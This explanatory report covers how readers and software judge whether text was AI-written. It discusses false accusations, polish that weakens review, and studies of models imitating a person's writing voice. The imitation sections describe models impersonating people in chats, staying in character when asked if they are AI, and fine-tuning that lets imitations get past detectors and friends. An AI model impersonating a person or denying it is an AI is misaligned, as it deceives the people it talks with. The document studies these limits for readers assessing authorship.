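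Students describe the stress of having to prove their innocence. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) found 108 social media posts by students reporting false accusations, about 90% of them negative in tone. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) quotes a post about a student whose teacher asked ChatGPT whether it had written the student's essay. ChatGPT said it had, and the student then had to explain to several teachers and school board members how AI works. Students who haven't been accused also post about their fear that they will be.

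Drafting records can't refute every accusation of AI use, because some aren't really about authorship. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a short exchange in which one person answers another with "this feels very chatgpt". Some students read the reply as a way of dismissing the other person's opinion. Seven of the 36 book reviews that expressed suspicion of AI use also gave no evidence, and they seem to have used "AI" mainly to mean "bad".

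### How writers adapt

McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions. She sometimes leaves out commas she would once have used, hoping the inconsistency will look human, and she has given up the em dash after decades of use.

The comedy writer Ginny Hogan had the same experience with an editor who knew her work. *What the AI inquisition means for writers* (Hogan, 2026) describes an essay she wrote for a website whose house style she had matched for years. The editor told her that a detector had rated it 20% AI and asked for a rewrite. Hogan lowered the score by making some sentences shorter and sloppier, which took the essay further from the website's style.

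Wolkovich's journal gave her a list of wording to consider changing so reviewers would be less likely to think of ChatGPT. The list included "the tyranny of terroir", a phrase she had written herself. She asks where this would end, since models will learn from whatever people write next and writers would have to change again.

Trying to sound human seems to help a little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared 1,999 pairs of documents. In each pair, one writer had seen a warning about AI detection and the other had not. The judges picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Someone who wants to pass off an AI draft can make the same effort, so checking for register mismatch will miss some of the cases it should catch.

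People who edit AI drafts tend to remove only the best-known signs. When participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) revised AI drafts towards their own style, they removed 23% of the 254 em dashes but seldom removed words associated with AI. The em dash is therefore an especially poor guide to a single document, even though it has spread with AI. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) found em dashes in the Discussion sections of almost one in five medical preprints in 2025, roughly three times the earlier share, but warns against treating them as proof about any one paper.

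Other writers do the opposite and absorb AI phrasing from what they read. Kahl (2026), in *The Author Who Never Used AI*, argues that a writer who never uses AI can still inherit its judgments, not just its phrasing. That is an opinion, and it would be very hard to test. But even the spread of vocabulary makes readers more likely to mistake honest prose for AI writing.

When people absorb AI phrasing, their recent writing moves closer to an AI draft, so a draft stands out less. But people who roughen their prose to avoid suspicion create a mismatch with their earlier writing. For example, a client who has read McGraw for twenty years could reasonably wonder why her usual em dashes and commas are missing.

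Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 documents, people who submit unverified AI content learn to disguise it, so the reviewer notices a mismatch in 45% of those documents instead of 60%. Suppose also that honest writers' efforts to avoid suspicion raise the mismatch rate for human-written documents from 5% to 10%. The likelihood ratio then falls from about 2.5 to 1.7.

### Why polished drafts get an easier reading

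The smoothness that alarms the colleague's manager might reassure someone who has never read her notes. In 2026, Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, tested the effect of AI polish. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analyzed 903 responses after removing suspicious ones. Each participant reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk.

The proposal contained two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests. Atlassian randomly assigned each reviewer to an unpolished version, a version polished by AI, or the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft". Reviewers of the polished version without a label differed from those of the unpolished one as follows:

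| Measure | Effect of AI polish |
|---|---|
| Noticing that there was no plan to get people to use the site | 22% less likely |
| Noticing the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% longer |
| Agreeing that the author had put in high effort | 1.7 times as likely |
| Rating the draft as highly finalized | 2.5 times as likely |

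The reviewers spent longer on the polished version and still found fewer flaws, so skimming does not explain what they missed. Its finished look may have made them assume that somebody had already settled the basic decisions, or its wording may have been harder to read and left them less attention for the plan itself. Atlassian's results fit both explanations.

With the label, the share of reviewers who rated the draft as highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were as willing to criticize it as they were the unpolished version. They gave the author no less credit for effort (69% rated it high, against 64% without the label). Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely cancels the effect of polish. But the labeled version also came with an explicit request for feedback, which could explain much of the change. Atlassian also did not report how many reviewers of the labeled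 draft found the flaws, which is the result that matters most for oversight.

The study also used only one proposal, and an AI coded the reviewers' open-ended answers. There was no version polished by a human editor, so the effect may come from polish in general. Managers and people over 45 spotted the flaws about equally often with or without AI polish, while entry-level staff and people under 30 did much worse with it. If that holds elsewhere, senior managers are less likely to miss flaws in a polished draft than the junior colleagues who are often asked to look it over first.

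Readers also give writers the benefit of the doubt when they have been told to consider AI. Zhu and Molnar told one group of participants that the sender of an email might have written it alone or had a chatbot generate all of it. On a standardized scale, this group's average impression of the sender was 0.13. It was 0.39 among people who were told that the sender wrote the email and −0.94 among people who were told that an AI did. Their formula then gives the probability of AI use that the uncertain group's ratings imply:

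p = (0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.19

These readers treated the email as about four times as likely to be human-written as AI-generated, but ChatGPT had generated all the emails in the experiment, and the researchers had barely edited them. The implied probability of AI generation was lowest, at 14%, for a job applicant's cover letter, where the sender has an obvious reason to want polished prose.

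People may be even less suspicious of senders they know. Participants guessed that 42% of Americans had at some point used a chatbot to write or edit messages, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Managers who think the same way will be least suspicious of the people whose writing they know best, who are also the only people whose register mismatches they could recognize. The survey dates from November 2024, so readers may have become warier since. Kadoma and colleagues' participants were far more suspicious, but they had to judge every text, while Zhu and Molnar's participants only rated the sender.

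A familiar style shouldn't reassure a reviewer much either. In the original 1,000-document example, if the reviewer notices no mismatch, the chance of unverified AI content falls only from 10% to 6%.

### Discounting generic prose

Some readers have a reason to keep paying attention to style whether or not it helps them detect AI. The head of Silverchair, which makes software for academic publishers, knows how the company's leaders argue. If a document lacks their way of arguing, the head gives it less weight, because generic prose "carries no signal about who thought about it or how hard".

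Smooth prose is no longer evidence of effort, so the signaling argument for trusting it fails and readers should stop giving credit for it. They can do this without deciding who wrote the document. It would also have helped Atlassian's reviewers, who credited the polished draft with more effort although the underlying plan was the same.

The policy also saves time. Silverchair cites a BetterUp and Stanford survey in which 40% of full-time employees had received workslop in the previous month, and each instance took nearly two hours to fix. Readers who are wrong about authorship can still be right about quality. For example, a buyer who wrongly blames ChatGPT for a book from 2018 may still have good reason to want a refund. The book reviews that alleged AI authorship complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviews did.

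Silverchair's own post is an awkward case for this policy. The head wrote it as an email, polished it with Claude, and then used Claude again to turn it into a blog post and cut it by a third. An AI detector rated the result 100% AI-generated. The head says the judgment in it is human and that neither a detector nor a reader can tell whether it is. If that is true, a reader who discounted the post for sounding like AI would have ignored an argument that somebody had thought through.

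The policy is also hard on the people who already attract false alarms. Second-language researchers who stick to standard phrases have usually put their thinking into the data and the reasoning, and so have people who write exam guides or safety procedures. A personal voice would be out of place in much of this work, so readers can't judge from its absence how hard the author thought. Readers who mark the whole document down for it are penalizing the author for following the conventions of the genre.

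In practice, it is hard to discount prose without penalizing its author. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* and has received a flood of AI submissions, told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting a story without accusing its writer protects the writer's reputation, and an editor who can buy only a few stories has to reject most submissions anyway. But a writer who is wrongly suspected still loses the sale, and she has no accusation to appeal against.

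The argument for discounting therefore justifies giving less credit for polish, but not discounting the content. It is also stronger for someone like the head of Silverchair, who knows how the authors normally argue, than for a stranger who finds the prose bland. The colleague's manager would be right to stop treating her smooth paragraphs as proof that she worked hard on the report. He still wouldn't know whether her pump figures are correct, but he could ask how she got them, which an honest author could explain in a few minutes.

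## Software tests of how well models imitate a writer's voice

The manager grew suspicious because the report did not sound like his colleague. He might not have noticed if she had pasted some of her old reports into the chatbot and asked for the same style. This is prompted imitation, in which a model copies a writer's style from samples or instructions in its prompt. Researchers have tested it with authorship verification software, which measures whether two texts are close enough in style to have the same author. Most of the imitations failed, except where the software could also respond to a text's topic.

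### Everyday writers in four genres

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested AI imitations of 400 ordinary people who had written emails, news articles, forum posts or blogs. An AI first wrote a neutral summary of each of about 40,000 real texts. A model then wrote a new text with the same content, using the summary and five randomly chosen samples of the author's other writing. Four of the six models also did the task from the summary alone.

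Wang and colleagues scored the results with software that they had trained on human texts by the same authors. The verification score is the share of AI texts that the software matched to the author of the real text behind the summary. The attribution score is the share for which the right author was among the software's top five guesses, out of 50 to 150 candidates. These are the ranges for the four models that did the task both ways:

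| Genre | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 84–88% | 87–93% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% | 27–29% | 56–62% |
| Forums | 49–57% | 56–66% | 19% | 26–36% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 16–20% | 38–44% |

High verification scores for news and email are weak evidence that a model has captured a writer's voice. The scores were already 85% to 94% when the models had seen no samples, and a model can't imitate a style it has never seen. Content likely explains these scores. Wang and colleagues note that their attribution software uses topic as well as style, and that journalists tend to cover distinct subjects. Topic probably helped even more with verification, because the software compared each AI text with a real text on exactly the same subject.

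The samples did help with email and blogs, roughly doubling the attribution scores, though some of that gain could come from content, since old emails mention the author's usual projects and contacts. About four in five blog imitations still failed verification. An imitation can pass the attribution test by being closer to its target than to most other bloggers, yet still be too different to pass as that person's work.

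Raising the number of samples from two to ten barely changed the models' scores. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. In a follow-up with three models, it cut the attribution score for email from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a narrow selection shows too little of the author's range.

They also ran the texts through GPTZero, an AI detector. GPT-4o's news articles passed verification 95% of the time, but GPTZero classified only 0.1% of them as human. A text can therefore pass a test of whether it matches its nominal author and still be detected as AI-written. GPTZero may have been especially good at detecting text from OpenAI's models, because it classified 54% of the emails by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as human.

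### When the topic doesn't help

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found nearly the opposite for email. Both studies used GPT-4o and emails by employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. But Zeng and Nini had the model rewrite somebody else's text in the target's style. They did the same with text messages and tweets. Their four kinds of prompt ranged from a one-sentence instruction to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on them.

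They checked the results with six verification methods. Three of these compare patterns such as character sequences and grammatical words, and for these the researchers first replaced nouns, verbs and other topic words with labels for their part of speech. The other three are neural networks, including LUAR, the one that Gupta and Ishihara used to measure distances between Amazon reviews. Zeng and Nini converted each method's score to a log-likelihood ratio:

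LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ]

A positive value supports the claim that the target wrote the text, a negative value counts against it, and a value near zero is inconclusive. The vast majority of values were negative in all three genres. The elaborate prompts did not consistently do better than the one-sentence instruction. One neural network, AdHominem, mostly gave values near zero.

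Zeng and Nini do not report plain error rates. They report how each method's rejection rate changed between texts by other people and AI imitations:

change = (R_AI − R_human) / R_human

Here R_human is the share of texts by other people that the method correctly rejects, and R_AI is the share of imitations that it rejects. Two methods rejected imitations slightly less often than human texts. But LUAR's rejection rate for emails rose by 69%, and the rate for a method based on character sequences rose by 40%.

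The 69% looks large partly because LUAR, which did well against GPT-4o, was poor at telling the employees apart. A rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR correctly rejected at most 59% of the human emails (1 / 1.69). The study also used only one source text per genre, and a different text might have been easier or harder to disguise.

Even so, it is the better test of whether a model can reproduce a voice, because writing about the right topic did not raise the model's score. Wang et al.'s setup is closer to what happens at work, where the colleague would ask for a report about pumps, her usual subject. If her company checked reports with software that responds to topic as well as style, the software could pass an AI draft simply because it was about pumps.

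### Copying or imitating

Gupta and Ishihara tested six newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. They picked the 100 Amazon reviewers in their collection whose style was most consistent. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a different kind of product in the same style. Half the prompts contained only a brief instruction, and the rest added guidance on style and a rule against copying sentences or phrases. An imitation passed if its distance from the three reviews was below 0.2648, Gupta and Ishihara's same-author threshold.

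Gemini 3 Pro passed in 32.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. The writers' own reviews would all have passed, because Gupta and Ishihara kept only people whose reviews all fell within the threshold of one another.

In the wider collection, roughly one in ten pairs of reviews by different people falls below the threshold. Another customer's review would therefore probably pass more often than an imitation by any of the six models except Gemini.

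Gemini's success seems less impressive because it repeated many sentences from the reviews it had read. To measure how much people repeat themselves, the researchers compared three of each author's reviews with the same author's other three. They found 58 exact sentence matches across the 100 authors. They then compared each AI review with the three reviews the model had read. Gemini's reviews contained 743 exact matches under the simple prompt and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. That is about 12 times the human figure, or between three and four matches per review.

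They also looked for partial copying by breaking sentences into short overlapping sequences and calculating the Jaccard score:

J = sequences that both sentences contain / different sequences in the two sentences together

In one example, a customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and the AI review contained "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The customer's sentence has seven three-word sequences and the AI's has eight. They share five out of ten different sequences in total, so the score is 5/10 = 0.5. For each author, the researchers took the highest score between any two sentences. These averaged 0.33 for people repeating themselves and over 0.9 for Gemini. The other models all averaged below 0.3.

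Gemini came close to these writers largely by reusing their sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 had only 11 to 17 exact matches per prompt, fewer than the writers had with their own work. Gupta and Ishihara regard its results as more like real imitation, though it rarely passed the tests.

Copied sentences really are in the colleague's voice, so they could reassure a manager as easily as they lower a distance score. They may also be wrong, because a sentence that was true of last year's pumps can be false this year. The manager can easily find copying by searching the colleague's earlier reports for the same sentences. Finding some wouldn't prove that an AI wrote the new report, since people reuse their own text, and people who write routine reports probably do so far more than Amazon customers do.

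### Which writers are easiest to imitate

Writers with a consistent style were easier to imitate. For each of the 100 reviewers, Gupta and Ishihara measured how far apart the person's own reviews were and how far the imitations were from those reviews. The two distances tended to rise together for every model except DeepSeek, where the link was weaker and not statistically reliable. The rank correlation was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok (1 would mean that both measures put the writers in the same order).

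This makes sense, because three reviews by a consistent writer all show the model the same habits. If one review is chatty, one is terse and one is a list of complaints, the model has no clear pattern to follow. Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured success. When a person's reviews are far apart, any new review will tend to be far from some of them, even one the person wrote.

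Gupta and Ishihara did not find that unusual voices were harder or easier for models to copy. They measured distinctiveness by how far each writer was from the most similar other writers. Its correlations with imitation distance were between −0.16 and 0.15, none statistically reliable. Most of the models wrote in a style far from all the human reviewers, so the distances between reviewers may have mattered little. With only 100 writers, the study could have missed a small effect.

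These results are a problem for anyone who relies on register mismatch. A manager can most easily notice a change in style among his most consistent staff, but they are also the people a model can imitate best. A distinctive style is no harder to imitate if it is consistent.

All 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, so the pass rates probably overstate how well these models would imitate a typical writer. The reviewers also wrote only in English and in one informal genre.

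### What software measures and readers miss

One reason the imitations failed is that people repeat themselves more than models do. Zeng and Nini compared the imitations with the target authors' real texts on three measures: the share of distinct words, how unpredictable the words are, and file size after compression. Repetitive text compresses to a smaller file because the computer can store a repeated phrase once and refer back to it. The AI texts scored higher on all three measures in every genre, so they were more varied than the real ones. The copying analysis fits this, since every model except Gemini reused the target authors' phrases less than the authors themselves did.

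A manager might notice a colleague's favorite phrase in the report, but he is very unlikely to notice that it uses a slightly wider range of words than she does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that variety of vocabulary still helps software tell text by Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini from human writing, though those models were not imitating anyone.

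Zeng and Nini suggest that some of the neural networks may have been detecting AI text in general instead of a poor match with the target. A test by Sawant (2026), in *PersonalBench*, supports this. Two fairly small open models imitated 50 bloggers, and Sawant measured the results with LUAR on a scale where 1 means identical in style. The main results come from Qwen 3:

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
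|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Imitation with five samples, and the blogger's real posts | 0.508 |
| AI text with no information about the blogger, and the blogger's real posts | 0.484 |

The imitations resembled their targets less than two unrelated bloggers resembled each other. Yet when Sawant compared AI texts only with other AI texts, LUAR quite reliably identified which ones had the same target, with an area under the curve of 0.918. The samples had therefore changed the model's writing in a way specific to each blogger, but the model's own style was still much stronger. Some of the gap may reflect differences in format and period, because the AI was writing from a short summary and the real posts date from 1999 to 2004.

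When verification software rejects an imitation, it may be detecting signs of AI that no reader would see in a text that has all the traits a colleague would recognize. Gupta and Ishihara similarly say that a text that fails against software may still deceive people, who seldom look closely at style. None of these studies asked human readers to judge the imitations.

A chatbot's judgment of whether a report sounds like its author may be unreliable. Sawant had a second AI model compare each text with a real post by the blogger. It rated only 30% of the blogger's real posts as possibly written by the same person, compared with 36% of the imitations made with the most successful prompt. A larger model might do better, but it would still need testing on texts of known authorship.

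Software also has more trouble with formal writing. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, had software choose between the author's real continuation of a 500-word passage and one that GPT-4o had written in the same style. The software picked whichever was closer in style to the opening passage and was right 82% of the time overall. It was right every time for transcripts of speech but only 55% of the time for academic prose, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-4o itself was asked to pick the human continuation, it did better than the software on academic prose (73%) but much worse on speech (33%).

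Abbas used only 100 passages of each kind and a style model that came last among the six that Gupta and Ishihara compared on Amazon reviews. Still, the result is a reason for caution about checking reports this way. Formal conventions leave an author less room for personal habits, and a chatbot's default style is already close to those conventions.

### Models from late 2026

Desai and colleagues seem to have run the only test of imitation on a model from the second half of 2026, a short experiment whose method differed from the others. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the name of the forum, with no writing samples. They then gave each comment back to Opus 5.5 and asked who had written it.

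Success depended on whether the person's writing was already familiar to Opus 5.5. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts (45%) that it rated as familiar and could identify from their real comments. It did so for none of the 149 accounts that it neither rated as familiar nor could identify.

This is weaker evidence of imitation than a pass in the earlier tests. Opus 5.5 was judging its own work, so it may have recognized its own idea of a user, including the user's favorite topics, where an independent program or an acquaintance would have seen little resemblance. The experiment does raise the possibility, which the tests with samples don't cover, that a model can imitate people who have published a great deal online without being given examples of their writing. The colleague's reports about pumps are presumably not on the internet, so a model would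 need samples of her work.

No published study appears to have given samples of an ordinary person's writing to GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5 and checked the imitations with authorship software. The low pass rates come from models their makers have since replaced, and newer ones could do considerably better. Opus 5.5's default style is already closer to human writing than its predecessor's, so it might have less of its own style to suppress. Repeating Gupta and Ishihara's experiment with current models would directly test whether they imitate better, provided the repeat also counted copied sentences.

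## Human tests of how well models imitate a writer's voice

Authorship software detects most prompted imitations, but it may be relying on traits that no colleague would notice. A manager compares a report with his own sense of how its author writes. Researchers have tested that sense by asking people whether a text came from someone they know. People who often read a person's messages can spot many prompted imitations, but they have more trouble when the model has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on that person's writing.

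### Three-minute chats with a friend

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In it, 114 participants exchanged text messages for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. The models imitated 12 people over about 1,000 chats. Some chats started from a topic that needs little personal knowledge, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favorite vacation. The researchers timed the models' replies to match each person's typing speed.

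Each prompted model saw a sample of 15 to 38 messages from one of the person's real chats. For fine-tuned imitation, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Each training example paired a conversation up to some point with the reply that the person had really sent, and training adjusted the model to make that reply more likely. All the models in this table could also look up facts from the person's old messages:

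| Chat partner | Share of chats in which participants thought it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.4% |
| o1, prompted | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25.0% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25.4% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the largest set | 44.4% |
| The real person | 70.5% |

Llama is a far weaker model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 500 examples were enough for it to do equally well. Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5.

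Participants also mistook their real friends for an AI 29.5% of the time. The study design encouraged this, because about 72% of the chats were with a model and participants learned the answer after each one. Their judgments were still informative, since they called the prompted Claude an AI 75% of the time, 2.5 times as often as the real person. For the best fine-tuned model, this likelihood ratio fell to 1.9.

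The prompted models' imitations were recognizable because they sounded too polished and far too enthusiastic, even when they had picked up the person's abbreviations or emoji. The fine-tuned models had the tone, but their sudden changes of subject or reversals of opinion revealed the imitation. Shi and colleagues suggest that people's real chats often refer to outside events, which the models had no access to.

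Participants who asked about recent news or their partner's whereabouts consistently identified the models. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. Questions about the news may work less well now, because a current model with web search could answer them.

The only traits that predicted who would notice were how often participants texted the person and how much experience they had with AI. Close friends and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted each other. Familiarity with someone's writing therefore seems to help more than knowing the person well. A manager who has lunch with a colleague every day but rarely reads her reports could be easy to fool.

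Most of the participants were computer science students in their early twenties. They probably knew more about AI and texted more than the average manager.

### What strangers accept and friends reject

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges who knew the writer with judges who didn't. A volunteer provided about ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions, half small talk and half about personal opinions. Several versions of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, answered the same questions. Seven people who had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years ranked the answers by how likely each was to be the real one. Five strangers did the same after reading a basic profile of the volunteer.

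The friends most often put the volunteer's real answers first, and they ranked the versions without fine-tuning lowest. The strangers put one of those versions, which could look up the volunteer's old messages, first, ahead of the real answers.

One question was whether the volunteer preferred big cities or smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities and gave a short reason. The version that strangers liked best also favored big cities, but with a line about sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger could easily take this for a thoughtful person's answer, but a friend might know that the volunteer doesn't hedge.

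Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly improved tone and brevity, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions. The friends found the versions that used both methods most convincing, though still less convincing than the real person.

Twelve judges and one volunteer make a very small sample. The differences look highly significant partly because the statistical tests appear to treat every ranking as independent, though the same few people produced them all. A volunteer with a blander style might have been much easier to imitate. Still, the friends' advantage fits what Shi and colleagues found about people who text often.

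### Friends against a friend's impression

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used a game for three friends to measure how well people can do the same imitation. One player chats with the other two at once without knowing which is which. One of the two behaves normally while the other pretends to be them, and the first player has up to ten minutes to decide who is real. To prevent trick questions about shared memories, the researchers set a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

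Ten groups of friends played 30 rounds, and players picked the real person in 17 of them (57%). That result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but it is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from 39% to 73%, so friends may be unable to do this or fairly good at it. Players who guessed correctly were more confident on average than those who guessed wrong (86% against 72%). The teachers who judged essays without knowing the students were not more confident when they were right.

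Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of their lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an extremely detailed prompt and no fine-tuning. For each reply, the model received the 50 most relevant extracts from an archive of about 434,000 messages, along with his personality test results, a description of his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part without being told beforehand that a player might be an AI.

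When the model competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, players picked the model in 7 of 10 rounds. When the author played against the model, they picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance.

The author's friends may still have been able to tell him from the model. With 20 rounds, players would have needed at least 15 correct guesses to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If they could pick the author 65% of the time, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four. The author also had to answer two chats at once, while a separate copy of the model handled each one, so he may have sounded a little less like himself.

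The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. Many friends found that the model copied the author's habits but overdid them. It used too many emoji and opened with the same greeting three times. One friend noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" too early, because the author tends to save it for the end of a conversation. Another had called the other players incompetent and expected the author to push back, but the model didn't.

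An imitation that exaggerates in this way could still reassure someone who only checks whether a colleague's favorite phrases appear. Checking how often and where they appear would be more reliable.

The samples also determine which register a model imitates. Early versions given only the author's family messages produced polite, reserved text, while one given only his messages on the dating app Tinder produced aggressively flirtatious text. If the colleague pasted three years of her blunt notes into a chatbot and asked for a twelve-page report, the report might well be as blunt as the notes. To get a report that sounds like her, she would need to supply some of her old reports.

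### Emails from someone the reader knows

Two older studies are closer to office writing. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024), in *Panza*, built an email assistant that anyone can fine-tune on their own sent mail. Fine-tuning for email needs an extra step, because people often write emails without a previous message to respond to:

1. A model reads each old email and writes an instruction that could have produced it, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday."
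2. The model then trains on these pairs until it can turn an instruction into an email like the original.
3. The user types a new instruction and gets an email in the same style.

To test the results, acquaintances of five authors each read 20 emails. They knew that a computer had generated some of them, but not how many, and they marked each email as credible or suspicious.

| Source of the emails | Found suspicious |
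|---|---|
| The author | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on most of the author's emails | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 75 emails | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning | 16 of 25 (64%) |

For the fine-tuned emails, a reader's suspicion was almost no evidence of imitation, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 or 1.3. But the sample is too small for a difference of one or two emails to mean anything, and the averages combine very different results for different authors. Five of the seven suspicious emails in the second row were imitations of a single author, and readers suspected every imitation of that author. For the other four authors, readers suspected 5 of 20 genuine emails and 2 of 20 imitations.

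The table does not show how fine-tuning compares with prompted imitation, because the plain model apparently had no samples of the author's emails to copy.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues also tested whether readers could recognize the author, because an email can avoid suspicion just by being ordinary. Evaluators matched emails from four models to their sources. Two models had trained on emails by people the evaluators knew, one had trained on a stranger's emails, and one had no fine-tuning. Evaluators correctly matched emails from the models trained on their acquaintances about 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so fine-tuning had reproduced something personal enough to recognize. Most of their mistakes confused the two acquaintances with each other.

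Only one test used a company's own employees. In a field experiment described in a 2024 paper by Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, employees read responses from their CEO and from an AI trained on the CEO's earlier communications. They correctly identified the AI's responses 59% of the time, only somewhat better than chance. They found responses less helpful when they believed an AI had written them, whoever the real author was. The experiment covered a single firm. Many executives also have help with their writing, so the employees may have had a less clear sense of how their CEO writes than a manager has of how someone on his own team writes.

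### Trained readers and fine-tuned fiction

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning helps models imitate a writer's voice comes from literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. Each wrote a passage of up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. The human writers and the prompted models got the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

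The prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 authors. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors from the list, using the author's complete works except the passages that the contest was based on. The training method was much the same as the email assistant's, pairing each excerpt with a description of what happens in it.

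Readers saw one human and one AI passage next to the author's original and, without knowing which was which, chose the one that better captured the author's style. The readers were the 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people without that training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. Here it divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI passage, then

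OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 1 means that readers had no preference. The shares in this table follow from the formula:

| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 0.16 (29% chose the AI passage) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Other college-educated readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Trained readers picked the AI passage about three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often, as the 8.16 figure might suggest. This is still a decisive reversal. Across both groups of readers combined, readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage in more than half of the comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors.

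AI detectors were also much less useful after fine-tuning. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Pangram's 3% is imprecise because there was only one fine-tuned passage per author, so it represents a single passage out of 30. But the drop is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

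Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning removed clichés. Trained readers tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-written, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none of it.

The fine-tuned models succeeded without copying. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no verbatim copying from the training books, and the new passages shared little wording with the originals. In contrast, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded largely by copying when Gupta and Ishihara asked it to imitate Amazon reviewers.

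The AI had to beat another imitator, not Atwood herself, so these results don't show that readers would mistake its passages for the real author's work. A creative writing student with a strong voice of her own may not be especially good at imitating others, so a fine-tuned model could win easily without closely matching the author's voice. In the tests with chats and emails, by contrast, readers also judged the real person's writing, which is what a manager would compare a suspect report with.

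Untrained readers could not choose between prompted AI and human imitations, and they hardly agreed with one another. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), compared the reasons readers gave. Experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax, while untrained readers mostly cared whether a passage flowed and was easy to follow. A manager who reads a report for its conclusions probably reads more like the untrained readers.

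Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the expert writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Writers judging their own voice

The colleague might also ask for an ordinary draft and edit it until it sounds like her. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people tried this with AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Software measured the edited drafts as closer to each person's unaided writing than the original drafts were, but they were still closer to AI text than to that person's own writing. They also resembled other participants' edited drafts more than they resembled anything the person had written alone.

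*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* reports that participants generally considered the edited drafts as representative of their style as the texts they had written themselves. Someone who hands in an AI-written report after editing it may therefore sincerely believe that it sounds like her. Her readers might agree, but the experiment didn't include ratings from anyone who knew the participants.

### What carries over to workplace reports

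None of these experiments used a long report, and the differences could make imitation either easier or harder to notice.

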